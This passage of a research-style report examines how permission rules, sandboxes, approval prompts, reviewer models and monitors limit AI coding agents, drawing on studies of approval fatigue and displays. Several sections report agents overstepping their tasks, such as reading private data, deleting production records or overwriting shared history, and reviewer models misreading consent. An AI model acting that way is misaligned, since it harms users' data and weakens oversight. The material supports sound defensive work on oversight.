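The count excludes systems in which a language model writes the enforcement code, since the model may write it differently each time and an attacker's text could influence it. The exclusion makes sense when the model writes new code for every request. If the model writes the code once and a person checks it, the code runs like any other program, and the main danger is that it enforces the wrong rule.

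Michael and Roesner conclude that no system combines low user effort, formally defined policies and deterministic enforcement, although their lists include FORGE under all three. They found no system whose enforcement software has been proven correct, and even such a proof would not show that the policy expresses what the user meant.

That gap can appear as soon as a developer turns the production-data instruction into a rule. The closest match to "Never delete production data without asking me" is an ask rule. A deny rule, which the wording suggests, would block the deletion even after the developer agreed to it. In Claude Code, a developer who wants no prompts for the test database has to write an ask rule that excludes it, because a matching ask rule takes precedence over a narrower allow rule.

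Each part of the sentence also requires a decision that software cannot make alone:

| Words | What software can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "delete" | Whether a command removes records or tables | Whether overwriting or archiving a record counts |
| "production" | Whether a database address is on a list | Which databases belong on the list |
| "data" | Which tables a command affects | Whether logs and backups count |
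| "without asking" | Whether an approval exists for this request | Whether one approval covers a single command or the whole clean-up |
| "me" | Which account gave the approval | Whether a colleague may approve instead |

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, show how a precise rule can miss an obvious harm. If a rule covers only reading emails and sending replies, an agent could read an email, leak a password and then send a proper reply without violating it. They suggest a default-restrictive approach, which forbids every action that the rules do not expressly allow.

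Software could also use a model to classify a database as production or not. Barke and Murali discuss rules with ordinary-language conditions of this kind, such as whether food is "rotten", and note that a fallible model may have to evaluate them. The model might classify a database called "test" as production because it contains real customer names. But the rule would be only as reliable as the model's classification, even if ordinary code enforced everything else.

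Even the record of what happened can be ambiguous. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent hands a resource to a subagent, and a rule forbids taking the same resource twice without releasing it in between. The same run can satisfy or break the rule depending on when the log records the release. Similarly, if the developer approves a clean-up and the agent splits it into ten deletions, a log could show all ten as one approved action, or show nine of them as unapproved.

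### Protecting the production database in layers

Suppose the agent needs to clear old records from the test database and sometimes has to read production records to investigate a bug. The developer could add these controls:

| Control | What it adds | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An account that can only read production | The agent cannot delete production records through this account | Deletion with another credential, or disclosure of records it reads |
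| A sandbox that allows only listed addresses | Sandboxed commands cannot reach other databases, even with a stray credential | Harm at a listed address, or through a tool outside the sandbox |
| An ask rule for deletion commands | The harness pauses when a command matches the rule | Deletion in a form the rule does not match, or a mistaken approval |
| A required test before merging | Code that removes a table cannot enter the main branch if the test detects it | Other faulty code, or a command sent directly to the database |
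| A backup under a separate account | The company can restore records the agent deleted | Loss of records newer than the backup, or disclosure |

The first control does most of the work, since it prevents the deletion whatever the agent intends. But it is stricter than the sentence, which allows deletions after the developer agrees. To permit those, the developer could build a small deletion tool that runs outside the agent's reach and has its own database account. The process would go as follows:

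1. The agent sends the tool a request that specifies the table and the records to delete.
2. The tool counts the matching records and shows the developer the request.
3. If the developer agrees, the tool creates an approval that is valid once and only for those records.
4. The tool deletes the records and cancels the approval.

This resembles a rule in Barke and Murali's list, under which an action must carry a confirmation from an earlier request and no confirmation can be used twice. The tool cannot delete anything in production without an approval, provided that the agent cannot create approvals and the tool deletes exactly what it displayed. No permission setting can ensure that the developer understands the request before approving it.

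Several of these controls depend on the same decision about which databases count as production, so one mistake can make them all fail at once. If the developer overlooks a database, they may give the agent an account that can change it, leave its address reachable from the sandbox, omit it from the ask rule and never back it up.

A default-restrictive list makes this less likely. Suppose a company has ten production databases and three test databases, and the developer has a 2% chance of misclassifying each one, independently of the others. If the controls protect only databases on a production list, the chance that at least one production database is missing from it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the agent can instead change only databases on a test list, forgetting a test database only interrupts the agent's work, but listing a production database by mistake is dangerous. If each of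 the three entries has a 2% chance of being such a mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. The test list also protects any production database the company creates later.

Neither list stays accurate on its own. If a colleague copies real customer records into a test database to reproduce a bug, the database's address and permissions stay the same. Every control will still work as configured, but the agent will be able to delete the records.

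## Do approval prompts and standing rules protect users?

An approval prompt is an enforced control, because the harness will not run the command until somebody answers. But if a developer clicks "allow" on a command that deletes customer records, the harness runs it. The protection depends on how often people refuse actions they would later regret. Standing rules could make protection rely less on those refusals, since a user who has decided in advance does not have to judge each action in the middle of other work.

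### An experiment with user-written rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules that people write themselves protect them better than approval prompts. The 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in software, each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of these were necessary for the tasks the participant had been given, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

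Participants used one of three designs:

- 34 people allowed or refused every action themselves.
- 44 people had help from a model, which let eight of the actions run and passed the other ten to the participant.
- 35 people wrote standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

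| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and for their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

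The 53.9% understates the accuracy of the model in the second design. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones, so a person had approved every overreach action that ran in this group. Blocking all ten would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed.

### Why the rules settled so little

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. There were 245 occasions for overreach, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules postpone the decision, so the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

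Choosing "ask" was sensible given the options. Choosing "never" for every category would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the eleven necessary ones, including the airport ride. The exception was private information, where both of the day's actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. In that category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", but they did not know which actions were coming.

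It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. When a prompt concerned overreach, people with their own rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who approved each action:

| Overreach action | Approve each action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
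| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These rates are not quite comparable, because people with rules saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask". Their "never" rules had already blocked some actions they would probably have refused, which raises the approval rate among the rest. But this can explain only part of the gap. If people with rules had been as willing to approve overreach as the people who judged every action, they would have allowed about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that led to prompts, the approval rate would have been about 50%.

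The rest may have arisen because writing rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions. Another possible reason is that prompts meant different things in each design. Participants with model review knew that the assistant asked about actions it was unsure of, so a prompt was a mild warning. Participants with rules knew that a prompt appeared because of their own earlier choice, which gave them no reason to be suspicious. Yan's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, so how in control they felt did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

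Participants also sometimes approved kinds of actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, they said how the assistant should handle eight examples. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example later had to decide on a matching overreach action because their rule was "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons, since a concrete request can look more acceptable than an abstract one.

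### The limits of a simulated day

The session took about 11 minutes, and participants had nothing at stake because the assistant had no access to real accounts. People may guard their own messages more carefully than fictional ones. Participants may also have been unusually alert, because seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than most users would encounter in a day.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, whether or not the user welcomes it. One such action was an airport call to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and nearly everyone approved. The pattern holds when that call is excluded, with approval rates for overreach of 32% among people who decided on each action themselves, 40% with model review and 61% with user-written rules. The group with rules did about as well as the group with model review when measured against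 participants' own earlier preferences.

The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show that writing the rules caused the weaker protection. Not all participants were assigned at random, because Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules. The extra recruitment did not create the result, because the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points in the original random sample, though that sample had only 16 people in the group with rules. The rules also covered broad categories, and narrower ones, such as "allow messages to my roommate", might have led fewer people to choose "ask".

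### Matching tools to rules

A rule about deleting things works only if the software can identify which tools delete them. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand. A real product would need to do this automatically for tools from many developers, so Yan also built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. It gives a model each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and the model labels what the tool can do.

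Three people labelled 120 tools to check the model's labels. Of the 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model gave exactly the same set of labels as the people for 69 and identified the main action correctly for 90. The sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy might be higher on ordinary ones.

When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%. Most of the remaining misses were confident mistakes, so the user would not have seen a prompt.

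The program also labels each tool once and does not examine individual calls. If a database tool can both read and delete records, its label covers both, so a "never" rule on deletion would also block reading. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

### How developers handle prompts

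Developers know more than Yan's participants about what a command does, but many do not read every request. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were reporting their own carelessness.

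In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is accurate, a prompt about deleting production data is among those they are most likely to read. But the prompt has to look dangerous, and a live database's name may not show that it is live. Time pressure can also keep users from looking closely. One interviewee said that approving something every ten seconds cancelled out the speed gained from using an agent.

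In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to find out whether people who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets such as passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

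How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor guide to whether they examine approval prompts. This is probably because they can inspect code after the agent has finished, but a prompt requires them to predict what a command will do. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what an agent has changed, less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive or privileged commands.

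The 61% figure makes developers seem more careless than the answers for individual actions do. The share of developers who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, and they did not examine the commands themselves.

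Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more cautious. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to be fully explained by heavy users hearing about more incidents and tiring of more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These correlations come from a volunteer sample and do not show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but they suggest that warning developers about agents will not by itself make them read the prompts.

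### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's logs are the main source on how often users approve permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users are approving prompts by reflex, though it adds that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

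The approval rate cannot show which of these explanations matters more. Suppose a share d of prompts concern actions the user ought to refuse. The user refuses those with probability h, and refuses acceptable actions with probability f. The overall refusal rate is then

d × h + (1 − d) × f

A refusal rate of 3% could come from a perfect judge who faces unacceptable requests 3% of the time (d = 0.03, h = 1, f = 0). If unacceptable requests are rare, the same rate could come from somebody who refuses only one in ten of them, along with 3% of acceptable requests (d = 0.001, h = 0.1, f = 0.03). Safety depends on h, the share of unacceptable requests that are refused, which cannot be calculated from the approval rate alone.

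Yan's experiment supports the same point with real people. Participants who were asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreach and 6% of the necessary actions. If only one action in 100 had been overreach, people refusing at these rates would have approved 0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 93% of the requests. That is almost the same rate as in Anthropic's earlier figure, even though these people would have stopped most of the overreach.

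To measure h directly, researchers have to insert requests that people ought to refuse. Anthropic reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. The experiment replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the actions, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that auto mode had allowed.

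This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. It still may not carry over to a developer's own project, because the testers knew they were in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results to support making auto mode the default. Even a developer who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would have approved more than half of them.

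Participants in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of overreach, over four times the testers' rate. The tasks differed in ways that could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", which people can understand without technical knowledge. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were overreach. A developer's prompts usually contain shell commands, and a dangerous one might follow dozens of harmless ones.

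In the earlier example of backing up a production database, the agent would make an unapproved deletion about once every five years. If a prompt appeared before each one and the developer refused 13.6% of the deletions, one would go through about once every six years. If the developer refused 60%, one would go through about once every 12 years. Neither experiment tested this kind of deletion, but a prompt would have to stop far more than 60% of such deletions to replace the backup.

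Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The mode may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own modes and only flagged sessions were graded.

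A model that reviews an agent's actions in place of a person can also approve actions the user didn't want. An earlier version of the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for instance, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. It might make the same mistake with a developer who asks an agent to clear out old records. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

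### Attention and repetition

Most people also ignored permission requests on phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Just before installing an app, Android at that time listed everything the app would be able to access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In both groups, about 17% looked at the list. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know the list existed.

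People could look at the permissions and still not understand them. The survey asked each person about three permissions, and only 3% answered all three questions correctly. Large category headings seemed to mislead people. For example, a permission that let an app make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as correctly said it allowed calls. A developer could similarly misread an agent's request by relying on its title instead of the full command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 25.2% said they focused on the command or title.

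Repetition probably made people less attentive. Three of the ten laboratory participants who knew about the permissions but did not look at them said, unprompted, that they used to. Felt and colleagues suggest that these participants had grown tired of the warnings, which appeared for about 90% of apps. Salerno and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite experiments that found habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, with security warnings. One was a 2015 brain-imaging study of warnings that changed their appearance to reduce the effect.

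Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, though people who had seen that many prompts may also have been working faster. But repetition explains only part of the problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Cutting the number of prompts from 50 to 5 would still leave most of the risk if people answered the remaining ones as they did at the start.

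Yan's results are also evidence against a simple link between fewer prompts and better decisions, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. But eighteen prompts in 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so we can infer little from the experiment about a full working day.

The comparison with Android has limits. Phone users saw an app's permission list once, before they had used the app, and had to accept all of it or go without the app. An agent asks about a single action during a task, so the developer has more context for the decision and gives up less by refusing. But the developer may face dozens of such decisions a day.

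### How experienced users supervise

Many developers turn off at least some of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an "allow" rule for shell commands. Most of these rules were broad. Some allowed every command, and many others allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything.

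Standing rules therefore failed in opposite ways for the two groups. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" and then approved the overreach themselves, whereas many developers wrote an "allow" rule so broad that it also covered dangerous commands. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, while the developers were probably reacting to many. Judging by these figures, neither group wrote many rules that forbade something specific.

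Developers who stop approving each action may still watch the agent. Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users, with around 10 sessions of experience, interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users also let the agent work without approval more often than new users, who did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

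That may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but interruptions are no substitute for a prompt before a destructive command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work. Interruptions also come too late to stop an action that takes a few seconds, like the deletion at PocketOS.

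Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to compensate with safeguards such as restricted access. The survey cannot show whether they watched the agents more closely instead.

### Asking at better moments

If people have limited attention for prompts, it may help to ask them where their answer matters most. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual permissions, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan is also easier to disagree with. A user may reject one because it is too complicated or misses a requirement, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people notice.

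Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of confirmation as a scheduling problem. According to Salerno and colleagues, Zhou's 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake might already have spoiled everything that followed.

A simple calculation shows why the middle course can be best. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent makes a mistake in 5% of them. The user notices every mistake at the next checkpoint, and the agent then repeats all the steps since the previous one. If a stretch has k steps, it takes on average 1/0.95^k attempts to get through it without a mistake. Suppose also that each check costs the user as much time as one step:

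| Checkpoints | Average steps | Average checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 16.7 | 1.7 | 18.4 |
| Halfway and at the end | 12.9 | 2.6 | 15.5 |
| After every step | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21.1 |

With these numbers, one extra checkpoint saves work overall, but checking every step takes more time than it saves. More checkpoints would be worthwhile if mistakes were more common or checks were quicker.

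The calculation assumes that the agent can repeat a step after a mistake. A checkpoint after the agent has deleted customer records cannot bring them back. For an irreversible action, the harness has to request approval beforehand, even if the request is rarely needed. Zhou and colleagues' result also concerns which timing people preferred, which does not show that they would catch more dangerous actions with it.

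### Predicting what the user would say

Software can also reduce prompts by predicting the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether an agent could share particular personal data with particular tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking tool. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that occasion only. To predict a person's answers, the researchers combined a language model, which received that person's earlier answers, with a method that finds people who have made similar choices.

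The combined system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. That is about 16 percentage points better than a program that always said yes, since 69% of the decisions in the data were to share. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always saying yes. It rose to 77.7% once the system had decisions from one to four earlier requests.

The most serious errors occur when a person would have refused to share. The system wrongly predicted that they would share in 15.2% of these cases. When it made only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the decisions and left the rest to the user. The task was also easier than in real use, because Wu and colleagues excluded answers that applied to only one occasion. In those cases people wanted to be asked again, and their answers are probably the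 hardest to predict.

Even a system that predicted users' decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The researchers included some requests for data that the tool did not need. When participants wrongly thought this data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, although every question carried a warning that the agent might ask for too much. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data. Salerno and colleagues similarly object that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline and so should not count as a lasting preference. A system that learned from the decisions of Anthropic's testers would have learned to approve most of the dangerous commands.

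## Can an interface show users what is guaranteed?

A developer who sees "Never delete production data without asking me" in CLAUDE.md can't tell from the file whether a permission rule, a hook or nothing enforces it. The harness loads and applies the permission rules, so it has much of this information and could display it beside the instruction. Researchers have tested only a few displays of this general kind, and no display that labels instructions by how they are enforced seems to have reached users.

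### Four tests for a design

A display can do well on one measure and badly on another, so each design needs four separate tests:

- Prediction: do users forecast more accurately what the agent will do, and what would stop it?
- Reliance: do they add protection where an instruction has none, and rely on software where it already enforces the limit?
- Harm: do fewer unwanted actions take effect?
- Effort: how much time does the display cost, and how much legitimate work do users refuse because of it?

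Trust is not on this list because more of it can be good or bad. Suppose an agent follows one instruction 98% of the time and another 60% of the time, and a developer expects 80% for both. An accurate display would move the two expectations to 98% and 60%, so their average would fall slightly, to 79%. A display that only reassures might raise both to 90%. A survey would record more trust with the reassuring display, but the developer would then expect the less reliable instruction to fail 10% of the time, when it actually fails 40% of the time.

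### More trust without better judgement

Karny and colleagues' companion-chatbot experiment (November 2025), in which people misjudged the effects of their own prompts, also tested a display. After writing a system prompt, 42 participants saw a circular chart of the traits it was likely to produce. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could then chat for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

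Participants who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13) and rated the chart 5.98 for helpfulness. But they wrote about as many versions of the prompt (1.64 on average, compared with 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar trait scores. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The experiment did not measure whether the chart made predictions more accurate, because participants predicted the traits only before seeing it.

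Even the effect on trust is uncertain. The group with the chart started with slightly more trust, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the ten survey comparisons, only trust after the chat showed a statistically significant difference. If the chart had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

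Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the chart to matter, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, and that one session was too short to learn to use the chart. They also suggest that people may have found it comforting to see some of how the system works. That comfort could raise trust whether or not the chatbot deserved it. The chart did give at least one participant a useful warning that honesty "wasn't prioritized" despite an explicit request for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

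A display can also make people more confident in their wrong judgments. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. For half of the answers, participants saw the usual record of the agent's steps. For the other half, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross and links to the evidence.

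When participants spotted an error, they did so faster with the list, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the usual record, participants were much more confident in the correct answers they accepted than in the wrong ones (an average of 5.05 out of 7, compared with 3.64). With the list, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher (4.82) and about the same as their confidence in the correct ones (4.71), so it no longer helped to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

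The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. A plausible cause is that the researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green check. A display of which instructions an agent has followed would have the same flaw if it relied on the agent's reports, but the harness can show which permission rules are active without relying on the agent, because it can read its own settings.

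### What people read into a padlock

Accurate information from a reliable source can still mislead. For decades, browsers displayed a padlock when the connection to a website was encrypted. The padlock was accurate, but it didn't show whether the site's owner was honest. Google has pointed out that most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also use encryption (iTnews Asia, *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*).

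von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 people in the US who used Google's Chrome browser. Only 11% chose a secure connection as the padlock's sole meaning. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, and 30% expected only other kinds of protection. The 11% may be too harsh a measure, because one option was "the website is secure", which somebody who understood encryption might also have ticked. It is harder to excuse the answers of the 30%.

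The researchers also showed participants a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% with no icon. Of the people who noticed that the padlock was missing, only 17% would have continued. The researchers then showed them a panel stating that the connection was secure, and the figure rose to 78%. The panel contained no information about whether the shop would deliver the goods.

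These answers show how much people may read into a narrow assurance, though they don't show that anyone would have been cheated, since the purchases were hypothetical and the shop was legitimate. von Zezschwitz and colleagues recommend explaining connection security in a panel of this kind, where there is room for precise wording. That is sensible, but their own survey gives little reason to think it would be enough. They asked participants what the padlock meant after showing them the panel, and still only 11% gave the exact answer. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023, as RTÉ reported.

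A lock symbol or the word "enforced" beside an instruction would encourage the same mistake. A developer could think the agent cannot delete production data, when the control only blocks certain shell commands. The label "Blocks this command in the shell; other tools not covered" is longer but makes the control's limits clearer.

*Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) tested several privacy policy formats on 764 people, who found information faster and more accurately in standardised formats than in ordinary policies. A table of enforced limits might similarly help developers predict what an agent can do. But developers might find a limit in the table and still not act on it, and the table would mislead them if someone filled it in incorrectly.

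Wording can also affect reliance. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The label "The agent may ignore this" could therefore work better than "Read by the model", but this is a guess based on a rather different task.

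### Labels and warnings beside instructions

Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files proposes that agent products show whether a control backs each rule and mark the others as advisory, but it did not test either idea. About 4% to 16% of the security rules it examined had a built-in Claude Code control that could apply them, depending on how closely the control had to match. These figures include rules whose control the developer may not have switched on, and they exclude hooks. Most security rules would therefore be marked as advisory unless developers did extra work.

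Developers can't tell from a security rule's wording whether a control exists for it. According to an automatic classifier, 23% of the rules that used "never" had a control, compared with 19% of those with "do not" and 25% of those with "always", and the margins of error overlapped.

A language model could read the file and assign the labels, but Yan's results suggest that it would wrongly label some rules "enforced", which is worse than giving them no label. Yan's classifier was a language model, and human reviewers accepted only 35% of the matches it found between rules and controls. Often the control covered only part of the rule. For "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a permission rule can block the command but cannot detect whether a release is under way. A stricter prompt would probably do better, since Yan had told the classifier to count doubtful cases as matches.

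A safer method is to start from the controls. The developer would link an instruction to a particular permission rule, and the harness would show what that rule covers and whether it is active. Two labels would not be enough to cover the kinds of enforcement that Michael and Roesner distinguish. Labels based on their categories might read as follows:

| Label | What the user can count on |
|---|---|
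| The agent may ignore this | The harness sends the text to the model, and nothing else checks it |
| A second model reviews this | Another model may block the action, but can misjudge it |
| Waits for your approval | The harness runs no matching call until the user answers |
| Blocked in the shell | Software refuses matching commands, but other tools may still do the same thing |

A product could also display a warning whenever someone writes a prohibition that no control enforces. In Yan's sample, the classifier found security rules in 201 of the 481 projects, with a median of two per project, so most developers would see few warnings. One project had 78, and its owner would probably stop reading them. If the product warned about every unenforced sentence with a word like "never" or "must", it would display nearly ten warnings per file on average, many about matters such as code style.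 Limiting the warnings to security would make them more useful, but the product would then need a way to identify security rules, and the classifier missed about a third of those that the human reviewers identified.

### Showing what an action would do

A display can also help when a user is asked to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to covering all four tests. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten how the agent made the file.

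Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Two of the displays contained the same facts. One was a log that listed events in the order they happened. The other stated the events' combined effect in one sentence, linked to the events that supported it.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
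| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain: the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals, after adjustment, was 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy better as the displays improved, unlike in the experiment with green checks. One possible reason is that the statement described what would happen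 without labeling it acceptable.

The drawbacks of the fullest display are easier to see when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the fullest display would reduce unsafe approvals from 5.5 to 2.4, but it would increase refusals of legitimate requests from about 83 to 140 and reviewing time from 4.5 hours to 9.2. That is worthwhile if each unsafe action destroys a database, but not if it sends a slightly wrong file to a colleague. In practice, people would probably pay less attention if they saw so few unsafe requests.

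The participants saw correct statements, but a real product would have to work out which statements are correct. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. It flagged 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When the researchers let it block actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs instead of 104. They reasonably suggest leaving clear cases to the software and asking people when the monitor lacks evidence.

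A simpler addition would be a mark on actions that nobody can undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer, and the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied already asks for approval before irreversible actions. Neither study tested how such a mark affects people's decisions. Users may treat an unmarked action as harmless, so the display needs a third state for actions whose reversibility is unknown.

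### Previews and trial runs

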